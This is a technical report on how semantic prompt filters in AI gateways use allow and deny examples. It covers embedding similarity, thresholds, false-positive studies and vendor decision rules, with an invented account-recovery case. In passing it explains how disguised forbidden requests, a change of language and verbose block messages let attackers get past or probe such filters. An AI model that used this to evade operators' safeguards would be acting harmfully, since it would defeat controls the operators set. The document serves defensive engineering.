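# Allow examples and deny examples in semantic prompt filters

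## How a semantic prompt filter works and why it blocks legitimate requests

A semantic prompt filter screens requests before they reach a large language model. It compares the meaning of each request with stored texts, then blocks the request or passes it on. Stored texts that represent forbidden requests are called deny examples. A bank might store questions about laundering money, and a software company might store known attempts to make its assistant disregard its instructions. Because the filter compares meaning, it can catch a forbidden request even if the wording differs from every stored example.

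A semantic filter also blocks requests that merely resemble the forbidden ones. A customer who has lost a password and a thief who wants to use someone else's both write about getting into an account. Blocking the customer is a false positive, and letting the thief through is a false negative. Several vendors therefore also accept allow examples, which are stored texts that represent legitimate requests. The effect of an allow example depends on the filter's decision rule. Some rules called "allow lists" exempt a request from a block, while others restrict traffic further.

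### Embeddings, similarity and the threshold

The filter first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The list comes from a separate, fairly small model that developers train to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a filter that runs on the operator's own hardware. The model splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of numbers for each token, averages these into a single list of 384 numbers, and scales the result to length 1.

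The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products; the bottom multiplies their vector lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vector lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a higher value means the embedding model represents the texts as closer in meaning.

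In the simplest design the filter computes the similarity between the request and every deny example, keeps the highest value, and compares it with a fixed number, the threshold. Writing e(x) for the embedding of a request x, and t for the deny threshold:

block x if the maximum of cos(e(x), e(d)), over all deny examples d, is at least t

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter that uses this rule. Its developers started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from a public dataset, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept only those that at least one of two other safety models confirmed as unsafe. This left 13,811 deny examples. The developers then chose the threshold using a separate portion of the data.

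The design is attractive partly because it is fast. The embedding step in Reflex-Guard took about 35 milliseconds per request on a modest graphics processor, whereas Ahmed and colleagues reported 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a full language model that Meta trained to judge prompts. The design is also easy to maintain. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) points out that an operator can add newly discovered attacks to the database without retraining any model.

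Because the filter keeps only the highest similarity, one nearby deny example is enough to block a request, however far away the others are. Adding a deny example can therefore block more requests but cannot unblock any. An operator with only deny examples can fix a false positive by deleting or rewording one of them, or by raising the threshold, but each of these changes risks letting forbidden requests through.

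A threshold is also meaningful only for a particular embedding model. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) measured similarities for sentence pairs that human raters had judged almost unrelated. Most of the models scored these pairs between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 models scored them between 0.6 and 1. A deny threshold of 0.65 that works tolerably with one model could block nearly everything with another.

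### Why a legitimate request can lie close to a forbidden one

A similarity score combines the subject, wording, tone and purpose of two texts into one number, which depends much more on subject and wording than on purpose. "How do I stop people from breaking into my account" and "how do I break into people's accounts" share a subject and use largely the same words, so their embeddings tend to lie close together, although the first writer wants to prevent the harm that the second wants to cause.

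The best evidence for this comes from research on negation, where a small change of wording reverses the meaning. Cao used nine embedding models to compare the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase from a standard dataset. In eight of the models, the sentence was closer to its negation than to its paraphrase, and in the ninth it was equally close to both. In one model, the similarity score was 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation.

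Cao also ran the comparison over a whole dataset. When human raters had judged two sentences roughly equivalent, the embedding models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 51.57% of cases. When raters had judged the two almost identical in meaning, the other sentence was closer in 77.25% of cases, so the models still failed in more than a fifth. Cao concludes that these embeddings reflect topic and sentence structure more than negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also treats the high similarity between a sentence and its negation as an ongoing problem for text encoders.

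Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that acts on such scores, including a guard meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. An instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and an instruction to administer it scored 0.9608, while the guard raised an alarm only for scores below 0.60. The high similarity between opposites causes missed alarms in that setting, but it would cause false positives in a prompt filter, where high similarity leads to a block.

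The audit is a small preprint by a single author, with ten text pairs in each cell of its main design, and some of its results are more favourable to embeddings. When Frias matched the pairs for how many words they shared, the two best of nine configurations separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well, scoring between 0.79 and 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better embedding model therefore helps, but a fixed threshold is still unreliable. The best cutoff moved by a median of 0.26 between pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few, and the filter has no information about which kind it is comparing.

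Neither Cao nor Frias tested requests to a prompt filter, and requests that differ in purpose do not always differ by a negation, so applying their findings to filters is an inference, though a fairly small one. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which measured signals inside a language model as it processes a prompt, offers some support. These signals separated harmful prompts well from routine requests, but much less well from harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The harmless set also contained a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials. Many operators would want to block that request, so what counts as a false positive depends partly on who labelled the prompts.

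### How often filters block legitimate requests

Published rates of blocking legitimate requests range from zero to about 80%, and much of the spread comes from the choice of test prompts. Most of the figures describe trained classifiers, which learn a boundary from labelled data, or commercial products whose inner workings are not public. They indicate how large the problem is for prompt filters in general but are only indirect evidence about filters that compare a request with its nearest stored example.

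The clearest comparison of commercial products is *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products. Unit 42 tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms that it did not name, each at its strictest setting, and finished before 10 March 2025. It sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts, including general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems, code review requests and some prompts that used words such as "kill" innocently. It also sent 123 malicious prompts, all of which had previously succeeded against a model.

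| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | Of these, code reviews | Malicious prompts blocked at input (of 123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 | 65 (53%) |
| Platform 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 6 | 112 (91%) |
| Platform 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 25 | 114 (92%) |

Code review was the only kind of request that all three platforms misclassified. One blocked prompt contained a somewhat complicated but harmless Python script for plotting high-dimensional data. Unit 42 suggests that certain keywords or formats in code may lead the filters to classify it as an exploit. Platform 3 also blocked 95 mathematics questions. Resemblance to forbidden subjects hardly explains these blocks, which Unit 42 attributes to an overly aggressive setting. Platform 3 stopped two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but produced 125 more false positives, so a high detection rate does not by itself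 require a high rate of wrongful blocks.

Reflex-Guard is closer in design to the filters discussed here because it works on embeddings, although a trained classifier makes the decision. Ahmed and colleagues report that one version blocked 5.4% of ordinary harmless prompts. This figure deserves some caution because the paper's results for another version are hard to reconcile. The paper claims that version had no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts at a threshold much stricter than the default, but reports a precision of 95.2% at the default.

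Filters wrongly flag more harmless prompts when those prompts share vocabulary with attacks. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, the first widely used test of this kind for detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). They identified words that are much more common in collections of attacks than in ordinary prompts, had a language model and three human evaluators prune the list, and then generated 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three of these words. A typical harmless use is a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning. Each of the four open-source detectors they tested wrongly flagged more than 40% of the prompts.

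Newer models do much better on the same prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives for two safety models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma. For Granite, a model family from IBM, the false positive rate rose from 1.77% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.62% on prompts with three, and the rate for two other models rose less. In a 2026 release note for the security company CrowdStrike, Lapine announces fewer false positives on harmless prompts with words such as "ignore", but gives no figures.

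Good results on NotInject are not enough to show that the problem is solved, because its prompts are short, artificial and by now well known. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) contains a harder set of 1,472 harmless prompts. Of these, 872 came from public collections of conversations and instructions, selected for subjects such as security and system prompts. The other 600 were written for the benchmark to look like attacks. Two annotators independently labelled a sample of 200 prompts as harmless or not, and agreed on 199.

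The best detector that Shire and Kim trained scored 0.988 out of 1 on the usual measure, F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It blocked only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but on the harder set it blocked 31% of the prompts from public sources and 48% of the purpose-written ones. Four ready-made detectors blocked between 15% and 80% of the full harder set. The two that blocked the least, both general safety models, caught fewer than half of the attacks in the ordinary test. Shire and Kim stress that these rates come from a stress test and do not predict what a deployed filter would do. That depends on how many of its prompts touch on the subjects in the harder set, and a helpdesk for security engineers will get far more of those than a recipe site.

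Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every setting for each of the three detectors they had trained, and none combined an F1 score of at least 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. The lowest average false-positive rate any of them reached was about 23%. In one training run of the best detector, 32% of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the blocking threshold. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on the purpose-written prompts, but many remained on the public prompts. Training on such prompts differs from storing allow examples, but the result gives some reason to expect that harmless examples mostly help requests that resemble them.

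Other work finds a similar trade-off between blocking harmless prompts and missing harmful ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one Granite model blocked 34% of harmless prompts and missed 51% of harmful ones, while Meta's LlamaGuard models blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed 78% to 96% of harmful ones. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 26.8% and a false-negative rate of 15.6% across tests of the small safety model it introduces. Over six rounds of added training data, catching more disguised harmful requests repeatedly meant blocking more disguised harmless ones, or the reverse.

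Filters that reason about a request can block fewer legitimate ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. An operator who prefers the speed of an embedding comparison has to supply the missing context another way, and can try to do so with allow examples.

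### A running example

This report uses an invented case, with invented numbers, to compare the products. An operator stores one deny example, D, "how to get into someone else's account", and one allow example, A, "how do I get back into my own locked account". A request matches D if its similarity to D reaches the deny threshold of 0.65, and it matches A if its similarity to A reaches the allow threshold of 0.80. The filter receives four requests.

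| Request | Similarity to D | Similarity to A | Result with D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: a user has forgotten a password | 0.68 | 0.84 | blocked |
| R2: a user wants to enter an ex-partner's account | 0.80 | 0.64 | blocked |
| R3: a forbidden request presented as account recovery | 0.72 | 0.82 | blocked |
| R4: a user wants a text translated | 0.10 | 0.12 | passed |

With only the deny example, the filter blocks R1, R2 and R3 because all three reach the 0.65 threshold. R2 and R3 are correctly blocked, but R1 is a false positive that needs to be fixed.

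Raising the deny threshold to 0.70 would release R1 and keep the other two blocked. But the same threshold usually applies to many deny examples and all traffic, so a forbidden request that scores 0.69 would also pass. The allow example is a narrower fix because it affects only requests near A. Its weakness, as the table shows, is that R3 is almost as close to A as R1 is.

The effect of allow examples on legitimate requests depends on which of three rules the filter applies. Under a restricting rule, a request passes only if it matches an allow example and no deny example. Under an override rule, a request that matches an allow example passes even if it also matches a deny example. Under a margin rule, the filter blocks a request if it is more similar to the deny examples than to the allow examples by a set amount.

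## Kong, WSO2 and AISIX: gateways where allow examples restrict traffic

Kong, WSO2 and API7 each develop an AI gateway, software that forwards an application's requests to a language model. Each gateway offers a semantic prompt filter that accepts deny examples and allow examples and applies the restricting rule. If an operator took "allow list" to mean a list of exceptions and stored A, the allow example from the running example, any of these gateways would still block R1 and would also block requests that used to pass.

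### How each gateway decides

Kong's filter is called the AI Semantic Prompt Guard. By default it compares only the latest user message with the operator's examples. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes a decision with these steps:

1. If the message matches any deny example, the gateway blocks the request, even if the message also matches an allow example.
2. If the message matches no deny example and the operator has stored no allow examples, the request passes.
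3. If the operator has stored allow examples, the request passes only if the message matches at least one of them.

Kong introduced the filter in version 3.8 of its gateway in September 2024. The changelog in Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard*, which runs to September 2026 and version 3.16.0.0, lists no change to this rule.

WSO2 has a similar filter in two products. For API Manager 4.6.0, WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail* defines three modes. Deny mode blocks prompts that match a deny example, allow mode blocks prompts that match no allow example, and hybrid mode applies both rules. The gateway infers the mode from which lists contain entries, so adding one allow example to a filter that has only deny examples switches it to hybrid mode. WSO2 still lists the filter in its documentation for version 4.7.0.

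The company's AI Gateway uses the same logic, but with a separate threshold for each list, both 0.65 by default. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail* for that product gives somewhat contradictory advice about these thresholds. It recommends values from 0.85 to 0.94 for most uses and warns that values from 0.60 to 0.74 may block loosely related prompts, but then suggests starting at 0.65.

API7 released version 1.0.0 of its gateway, AISIX, on 4 September 2026. AISIX checks the deny list first. *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, in API7's documentation, states that an allow match cannot override a deny match. New policies have no default thresholds, so the operator has to set one for each list in use, because scores differ so much between embedding models.

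WSO2's default allow threshold of 0.65 would have refused every support question in a test by API7. The company used OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small to compare customer questions with three allow examples about refunds, late packages and shipping addresses. According to *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the support questions scored between 0.309 and 0.574, while off-topic questions scored at most 0.180. An allow threshold of 0.3 separates the two groups. WSO2 names the same embedding model in a sample configuration, so an operator could easily use it with the default threshold, although the scores would differ with other examples.

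### The rule in logical form

Write D(x) for "request x matches at least one deny example" and A(x) for "request x matches at least one allow example". Once the allow list has an entry, the gateways share this rule:

block x if D(x) or not A(x)

If the allow list is empty, the second condition disappears and the gateway blocks x only if D(x) is true.

Applied to the running example, with a deny threshold of 0.65 and an allow threshold of 0.80, the rule gives these results:

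| Request | Matches D | Matches A | Result with D alone | Result with D and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: forgotten password | yes (0.68) | yes (0.84) | blocked | blocked |
| R2: ex-partner's account | yes (0.80) | no (0.64) | blocked | blocked |
| R3: forbidden request presented as recovery | yes (0.72) | yes (0.82) | blocked | blocked |
| R4: translation | no (0.10) | no (0.12) | passed | blocked |

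The operator added A to help the user who forgot a password. R1 matches A comfortably, but it also matches D, so it stays blocked. R4, which has nothing to do with accounts, used to pass but is now blocked because it does not resemble the only allow example. The operator now has two false positives instead of one.

The same thing happens with any pair of lists. After the operator adds allow examples, the deny list still blocks every request it blocked before, because D(x) does not depend on the allow list. The first allow example can therefore only add blocks. It changes the policy from "anything that is not forbidden" to "only what resembles this sentence". Later allow examples relax that restriction. For instance, a second one about translation would let R4 through, but no number of allow examples would let R1 through.

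The order of the two checks doesn't affect the verdict, because a request must pass both. WSO2's AI Gateway page puts the deny check first, while its *Semantic Prompt Guard*, which covers the filter's settings in AI Workspace, lists the allow check first.

The order of the checks does affect the error message. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, has a prompt guard that matches text patterns instead of meaning and checks the allow list first. Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard* documentation demonstrates this with an allow pattern for dollar amounts and a deny pattern for American phone numbers. A message with a price and no phone number passes. A message without a price gets the error "Request doesn't match allow patterns", and one with both a price and a phone number gets "Request contains prohibited content". The documentation describes the allow pattern as taking precedence, but it is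 only checked first and doesn't override the deny pattern.

The message depends on the order of the checks only when a request fails both, as R2 does. A gateway that starts with the deny list would report R2 as forbidden, and one that starts with the allow list would report it as off-topic. Order can also affect the logs. AISIX stops at the first result that blocks a request, so its log entry for a request refused by the deny list may contain no allow score.

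The restricting rule stops forbidden requests that resemble no deny example, as long as they also fall outside the permitted subjects. It also keeps R3 blocked, whereas a rule that lets allow matches cancel blocks would let it through. The restricting rule suits an assistant with a narrow job, such as answering questions about orders. There the allow list is only needed to check whether a request is on the right subject, and embeddings measure subject much better than purpose. The gap between 0.180 and 0.309 in API7's support example is encouraging, although it comes from a small set of questions. The approach is much less practical for a general assistant, because the operator would have to list every subject a legitimate user might raise.

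### Where the two lists meet

Kong publishes a sample configuration for an assistant that helps with IT work. In Kong's *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic*, the operator stores ten allow examples and ten deny examples, most of them short descriptions of a topic. A newer example, Kong's *Allow and deny messages using Valkey*, uses the same two lists and repeats that denied topics take precedence. Some of the entries are close neighbours:

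| Allow examples | Deny examples |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity best practices and incident response | Hacking techniques or penetration testing without authorization |
| System administration and configuration | Circumventing security controls or access restrictions |
| Programming concepts and language usage | Content unrelated to work, such as entertainment or dating |

An analyst investigating a break-in might ask how the attacker exploited a flaw in the company's server. The first allow example covers this as incident response, but another of Kong's deny examples covers instructions on exploiting vulnerabilities. If the request matches both, the gateway blocks it. Kong gives no scores for the sample, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

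The words "without authorization" are unlikely to help much, because the embeddings in Cao's experiments captured negation poorly. A prompt from an authorized tester would probably match that deny example too.

The deny example about entertainment and dating is mostly redundant because the allow list already blocks any request that doesn't resemble one of the ten work topics. The deny example changes the outcome only for requests that do match a work topic, such as a programmer's question about a bug in a dating app. Deleting it would let those requests through, but it would also let through off-topic requests that happened to score high enough against an allow example.

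WSO2's sample for combined lists contains a similar pair, allowing "Technical support question" and denying "Bypass authentication". A request from a customer who cannot log in could plausibly match both, and would then be in the same position as R1.

### Which text the gateway scores

Applications usually send the whole conversation to the model with every new message, so a gateway must decide which text to score. AISIX scores each message separately, starting with the newest. API7 says this is because unrelated history could dilute the score of a short violation. One forbidden sentence may only slightly shift the embedding of a long, harmless conversation. Scoring messages separately does not prevent the same dilution within a single long message.

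By default, AISIX checks only user messages, up to eight non-empty ones. The operator can include other roles, change the limit, or restrict the check to the latest turn, which leaves out anything the model has already answered.

The other gateways differ in which text they check. Kong can also include earlier turns, as the sample configuration above does, and messages from other roles. In WSO2, the operator names the field to check, and if that setting is empty, the filter embeds the entire request body as one text. Some of WSO2's samples select the first message of a conversation, and others select the last. In a chat application, selecting the first message would check it repeatedly and never score the later ones.

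Scoring each message separately works well for the deny list but makes the allow list much stricter. AISIX refuses the whole request if any message it scores fails to match an allow example. API7 gives "ok, thanks" as a message that can cause this, since it is harmless and common but does not resemble a question about refunds. When Apache APISIX checks the full history, it instead joins all the messages before looking for a pattern. In its documentation, a four-message request passes although only one message mentions a price.

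The risk of refusing a legitimate message grows with the length of the conversation. If each legitimate message independently has a 2% chance of failing to match the allow list, the chance that at least one of eight fails is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. Real messages are not independent, but the risk still grows as messages are added. A refused message can also cause further refusals. If the application keeps "ok, thanks" in the history, the next request includes it and fails too, however relevant the new question is. Checking only the latest turn may not help, because the model never answered the refused message, which may therefore still count as part of that turn.

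API7 advises operators to set the allow threshold according to the lowest-scoring message they intend to admit. This works if that message still scores above off-topic traffic, but a message like "ok, thanks" may well score below it. An operator could instead store a few pleasantries as allow examples, but this would admit other small talk too. Screening fewer messages also reduces refusals of such messages, but leaves forbidden text in older messages unchecked.

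A change of language can lower scores too. When API7 used text-embedding-3-small to compare forbidden requests with English deny examples, the median score was 0.448 for English requests and 0.362 for Chinese ones. Kong warns that a request in another language can get past a deny example for this reason. With allow examples, a similar drop would cause false positives instead. The lowest-scoring support question in API7's test cleared the threshold by only 0.009 in English, so a translation of it could easily fail. API7 did not report allow-list scores for Chinese, but it recommends writing examples in every language that callers use.

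### Repairs that work under this rule

Since an allow example cannot cancel a deny match, the operator has to change what the deny list matches or which requests it applies to. API7's measurements give some idea of the trade-off. On 1 September 2026 the company tested five embedding models with 250 texts, half in English and half in Chinese. The texts covered weapons, drugs, jailbreaks, disclosure of personal data and mentions of competitors, with four deny examples for each subject. Each language had 75 forbidden requests and 40 harmless ones, 25 of them on a related subject. The test was small, run by a vendor and used no allow examples, but it measured the kind of filter discussed here.

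The operator could narrow deny example D, "how to get into someone else's account", by changing it to "how to get into my ex-partner's account". R2 should still match, but R1 should score lower because the new text is less similar to a request about a forgotten password. Making the subject specific helps more than adding a condition such as "without permission", for the reason given above.

A narrower deny example will probably miss some requests that the broad one caught, so the operator may need several narrow examples to replace it. In API7's test, all five models caught every close paraphrase of a deny example, but four of them caught only 13% to 40% of the requests with the same goal but unrelated wording.

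**A higher deny threshold.** Raising the threshold to 0.70 still releases R1 under this rule, because R1 also matches A. The cost is missed attacks. API7's English results show how many forbidden requests scored no higher than the highest-scoring harmless request on a related subject:

| Embedding model | Highest related harmless score | Median forbidden score | Forbidden requests at or below the highest harmless score |
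|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.462 | 0.487 | 44% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.498 | 0.448 | 56% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.657 | 0.664 | 49% |
| bge-m3 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 57% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 12% |

A threshold high enough to let through every harmless request in the test would miss all the requests counted in the last column. These percentages are rough because each depends heavily on a single harmless request. Tolerating a few false positives does not help the weaker models much. When API7 set each threshold to block at most 5% of harmless requests, text-embedding-3-small caught 35 of the 75 forbidden ones and gemini-embedding-001 caught 67. Changing the embedding model may therefore help more than moving the threshold, although the operator then has to set every threshold again.

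WSO2's API Manager uses one threshold for both lists, so raising it makes the deny list block less but the allow list block more. Kong's sample configuration also has no separate threshold for each list. With text-embedding-3-small, API7 used 0.47 for its deny examples and 0.3 for its allow examples. A shared threshold of 0.47 would have blocked its support questions about order status, returns and cancellations.

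The wording of the settings can also mislead. WSO2 describes higher deny thresholds as "stricter blocking", but they block fewer requests because a prompt has to match a deny example more closely.

An operator can attach a policy to only some routes (the addresses at which the gateway accepts requests) and can often give different groups of users different routes. Kong can apply its filter to all traffic, one service or one route, and WSO2 attaches its filter to individual paths. AISIX can attach a policy to a particular model, team or API key (the credential that identifies a caller), among other things. A company could give its incident responders a route without the deny example about hacking and keep that example for everyone else.

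The drawback is that nobody screens the exempted traffic for that subject, including requests from someone who has stolen a responder's credentials. Attaching the policy more narrowly may also exclude more traffic than the operator expects. *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026) notes that a policy attached to a model does not cover calls to external tools made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting assistants to tools, because those calls involve no model.

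An operator can also put the two lists in separate policies. Where both policies apply, the verdict is the same as with one combined policy, because a request still has to pass both checks. But the operator can now attach the allow list only to the support assistant and keep the deny list everywhere. This would let R4 through for users of other assistants without weakening the deny list. R1 would still need one of the other repairs.

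### What a blocked caller learns

When a gateway blocks a request, its response can identify the example that matched and give the similarity score. This helps a developer find the deny example behind a false positive. A hostile caller can also use this information to learn what the operator has forbidden and whether each new attempt is closer to passing.

WSO2 lets operators include the reason a prompt was blocked in the error response, through a setting called Show Assessment that is off by default. In WSO2's example, the caller sees that the prompt was too similar to "How to hack into a system", with a similarity of 0.85. If a prompt isn't similar enough to anything on the allow list, the AI Gateway's message gives the highest similarity score and the threshold. WSO2 recommends the setting for tuning thresholds, and several of its sample configurations turn it on, so an operator who copies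 one of them into a public service would reveal these details to callers.

Kong similarly lets operators choose how much detail to return when it blocks a prompt. By default, it returns only a generic error that does not name the filter. Its verbose mode returns the matched deny example with a distance, where a lower number means a closer match. Kong advises keeping verbose mode for development and trusted internal callers.

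AISIX never returns the matched example or the caller's text. The operator can still investigate a block, because the log records the score, the threshold and the position of the closest example in the list. The cloud version also has a test panel that shows the example itself, but only to staff with permission to edit policies. Because the example is withheld, legitimate users aren't told what to rephrase and have to ask the operator. The error message does include the policy's name, which can reveal the forbidden subject, as "instruction-override-policy" does in API7's own example. The operator can avoid this by choosing a neutral name.

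## Pangea and CrowdStrike: benign examples that cancel a detection

Prompt Guard, a service from the AI security company Pangea, treats allow examples as exceptions to a block. Under the rule Pangea describes, storing A could release R1, which no number of allow examples would do in the Kong, WSO2 and API7 gateways. It could also release R3, the forbidden request presented as account recovery. CrowdStrike, which moved to acquire Pangea in 2025, offers a similar feature but explains how it works in much less detail.

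### The two lists in Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard looks for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. It can do this without stored examples from the operator. According to Pangea's *Prompt Guard*, the service runs each request through several analyzers. Some look for common attack patterns, some are trained classifiers, and others use a language model to judge the text. The application receives a verdict, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and the name of the analyzer that flagged the request.

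The operator can add two lists of examples to these analyzers. Pangea's *Prompt Guard Settings* presents the Benign Prompts list as a way to reduce false positives. If the service has flagged an innocent prompt, the operator adds that prompt to the list. Prompt Guard then compares each new prompt with those on the list and returns a benign verdict if it finds a match within a similarity threshold, which the operator can adjust. The list is off by default and must contain at least one prompt before the operator can turn it on.

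A match on the Malicious Prompts list, by contrast, makes the verdict malicious. The list is meant for attacks that the analyzers have missed. It too is off by default and has an adjustable threshold.

Pangea does not give a default value for either threshold or name an embedding model. The phrase "similarity threshold" suggests that the product compares embeddings, but Pangea does not confirm this. A calculation with cosine similarity is therefore only a model of the product and may not match how it works.

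Pangea's *Prompt Guard Config Management API Reference* also lists the minimum confidence needed to classify a prompt as malicious and the minimum needed to classify it as benign. These two settings are easy to confuse with the thresholds, but Pangea does not say that either one controls the example lists. Confidence usually expresses how certain a detector's classification is, which is different from how similar two texts are.

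Pangea also does not say what happens when a prompt matches both lists. It describes each match as settling the verdict, which cannot be true of both at once. There are at least three plausible designs:

- The benign match wins. If A is on the Benign Prompts list and D is on the Malicious Prompts list, R1 and R3 both pass.
- The malicious match wins. R1 and R3 both stay blocked, but a benign example can still cancel a false positive from one of the built-in analyzers.
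- The closer match wins. R1 and R3 both pass, because each is more similar to A than to D.

The second design would be sensible, because an operator who has listed something as malicious probably wants it blocked. It would also fit Pangea's stated purpose for the Benign Prompts list. But if the operator's own broad malicious example caused the false positive, adding a benign example would not fix it.

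An operator can distinguish the three designs by storing two harmless sentences, one in the benign list and one in the malicious list, and then submitting both. The sentences must be similar enough to match each other. If both are classified as benign, the benign match takes precedence, and if both are classified as malicious, the malicious match does. If each sentence gets the verdict of its own list, the closer match probably takes precedence. Storing the same sentence in both lists would be a worse test because the two matches would be equally close.

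### CrowdStrike's version

CrowdStrike (2025) announced on 15 September that it intended to acquire Pangea and use it to build a product for AI detection and response (AIDR). CrowdStrike (2025) announced on 15 December that the product, Falcon AIDR, was generally available.

The two companies' products are clearly related. McCorkendale (2025), in *AI Guard Malicious Prompt Detection Best Practices*, explains that Prompt Guard implements the Malicious Prompt detector in AI Guard, Pangea's wider set of checks. AIDR also has a Malicious Prompt detector, along with most of the other detectors listed in Pangea's *Recipes*. AIDR's API address, given in Pangea's *APIs*, still contains "aiguard". NVIDIA's *Pangea AI Guard integration* tells users of NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit to migrate from AI Guard to AIDR.

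The name changed again on 1 September 2026, when CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian as "the evolution of" AIDR and said it includes AIDR's threat detection.

AIDR may compare examples in the same way as Prompt Guard and use the override rule, but CrowdStrike's documentation doesn't confirm either. *Prompt Rules* lists Custom Benign Prompt Detection and Custom Malicious Prompt Detection as settings of the Malicious Prompt detector. CrowdStrike says operators can provide examples for each "for better accuracy", but gives no threshold, matching method or order of precedence. It also calls the examples "additional context", which would fit a system where they inform a model's judgement but don't decide the verdict alone. Operators can run the two-sentence experiment in AIDR's Sandbox, which shows how a policy handles a typed message.

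The same CrowdStrike page uses "allow list" for a restrictive rule. In the Language detector, an operator who chooses "Block all except" lists the permitted languages, and AIDR blocks the rest.

For several detectors, CrowdStrike advises lowering the threshold to make the detector more sensitive. An operator who also lowered the threshold for benign examples under an override rule, hoping to tighten security, would instead let more requests match an example and escape the block.

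AIDR lets operators define separate prompt rules for different parts of a policy, so a benign example for a support assistant need not apply to a coding assistant. This matters because the same request can be legitimate in one application and forbidden in another. McCorkendale gives the example of a health assistant whose instructions forbid questions about insurance. Asking it whether an insurer covers a colonoscopy isn't malicious, but Pangea's detector should flag the request if it also receives the assistant's instructions. A benign example about insurance would suit an insurer's assistant but would undermine the health assistant's restriction.

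The benign examples also apply to only one detector. AIDR has others for personal data, malicious links and topics such as criminal conduct, and nothing in CrowdStrike's description suggests that a benign example switches them off. They could still stop some forbidden requests that the example exempts, but they could also block a legitimate request that the operator thought the example would let through. CrowdStrike notes that a blocking action can prevent later detectors from running, so an operator who cancels one block may then find that a later detector blocks the same request. CrowdStrike also applies access rules before prompt rules, so a benign example cannot help a request that an access rule has already stopped.

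Neither company has published measurements of the examples' effects. CrowdStrike advertises 99% detection of prompt attacks, based on internal tests, but doesn't say how many legitimate prompts the product blocked in those tests or whether it was using custom examples.

### The override rule applied to the four requests

With D(x) for a deny match and A(x) for an allow match, as before, the override rule is:

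block x if D(x) and not A(x)

The gateways' restricting rule was "D(x) or not A(x)", so the two rules differ only in one word. With the deny threshold at 0.65 and the allow threshold at 0.80, they produce very different results:

| Request | Similarity to D | Similarity to A | Restricting rule | Override rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: forgotten password | 0.68 | 0.84 | blocked | passed |
| R2: ex-partner's account | 0.80 | 0.64 | blocked | blocked |
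| R3: forbidden request presented as recovery | 0.72 | 0.82 | blocked | passed |
| R4: translation | 0.10 | 0.12 | blocked | passed |

The override rule corrects the false positive on R1 and does not change the result for R4, so no false positives remain. R2 stays blocked because it is not similar enough to A. The drawback is that the filter now lets through R3, which it blocked before the operator added A.

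R3 passes because the filter exempts any text whose similarity to A is at least 0.80, regardless of who wrote it or how they intend to use the answer. The operator takes A to mean "people who want to recover their own account", but the filter stores only a direction and a threshold, with no separate information about purpose.

The operator cannot fix this by adding another deny example. If the operator finds R3 in the logs and stores it word for word as a deny example, its similarity to that example is 1, but R3 still passes because it also matches A, and under the override rule an allow match overrides a deny match. The only fixes on the lists themselves are to remove or reword A, or to raise the allow threshold. An operator who usually responds to new attacks by adding deny examples could easily miss this.

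Each additional allow example can only enlarge the set of exempt requests, because a request needs to match just one of them. A list that has grown over a year of complaints may therefore exempt much more than anyone intended. Some examples may also no longer be needed because the detector has improved. Lapine notes that CrowdStrike's March 2026 improvements to the Malicious Prompt detector apply without any configuration change. If an update like this stops the detector from flagging a harmless prompt, the benign example added for that prompt becomes unnecessary, but it may still exempt other requests.

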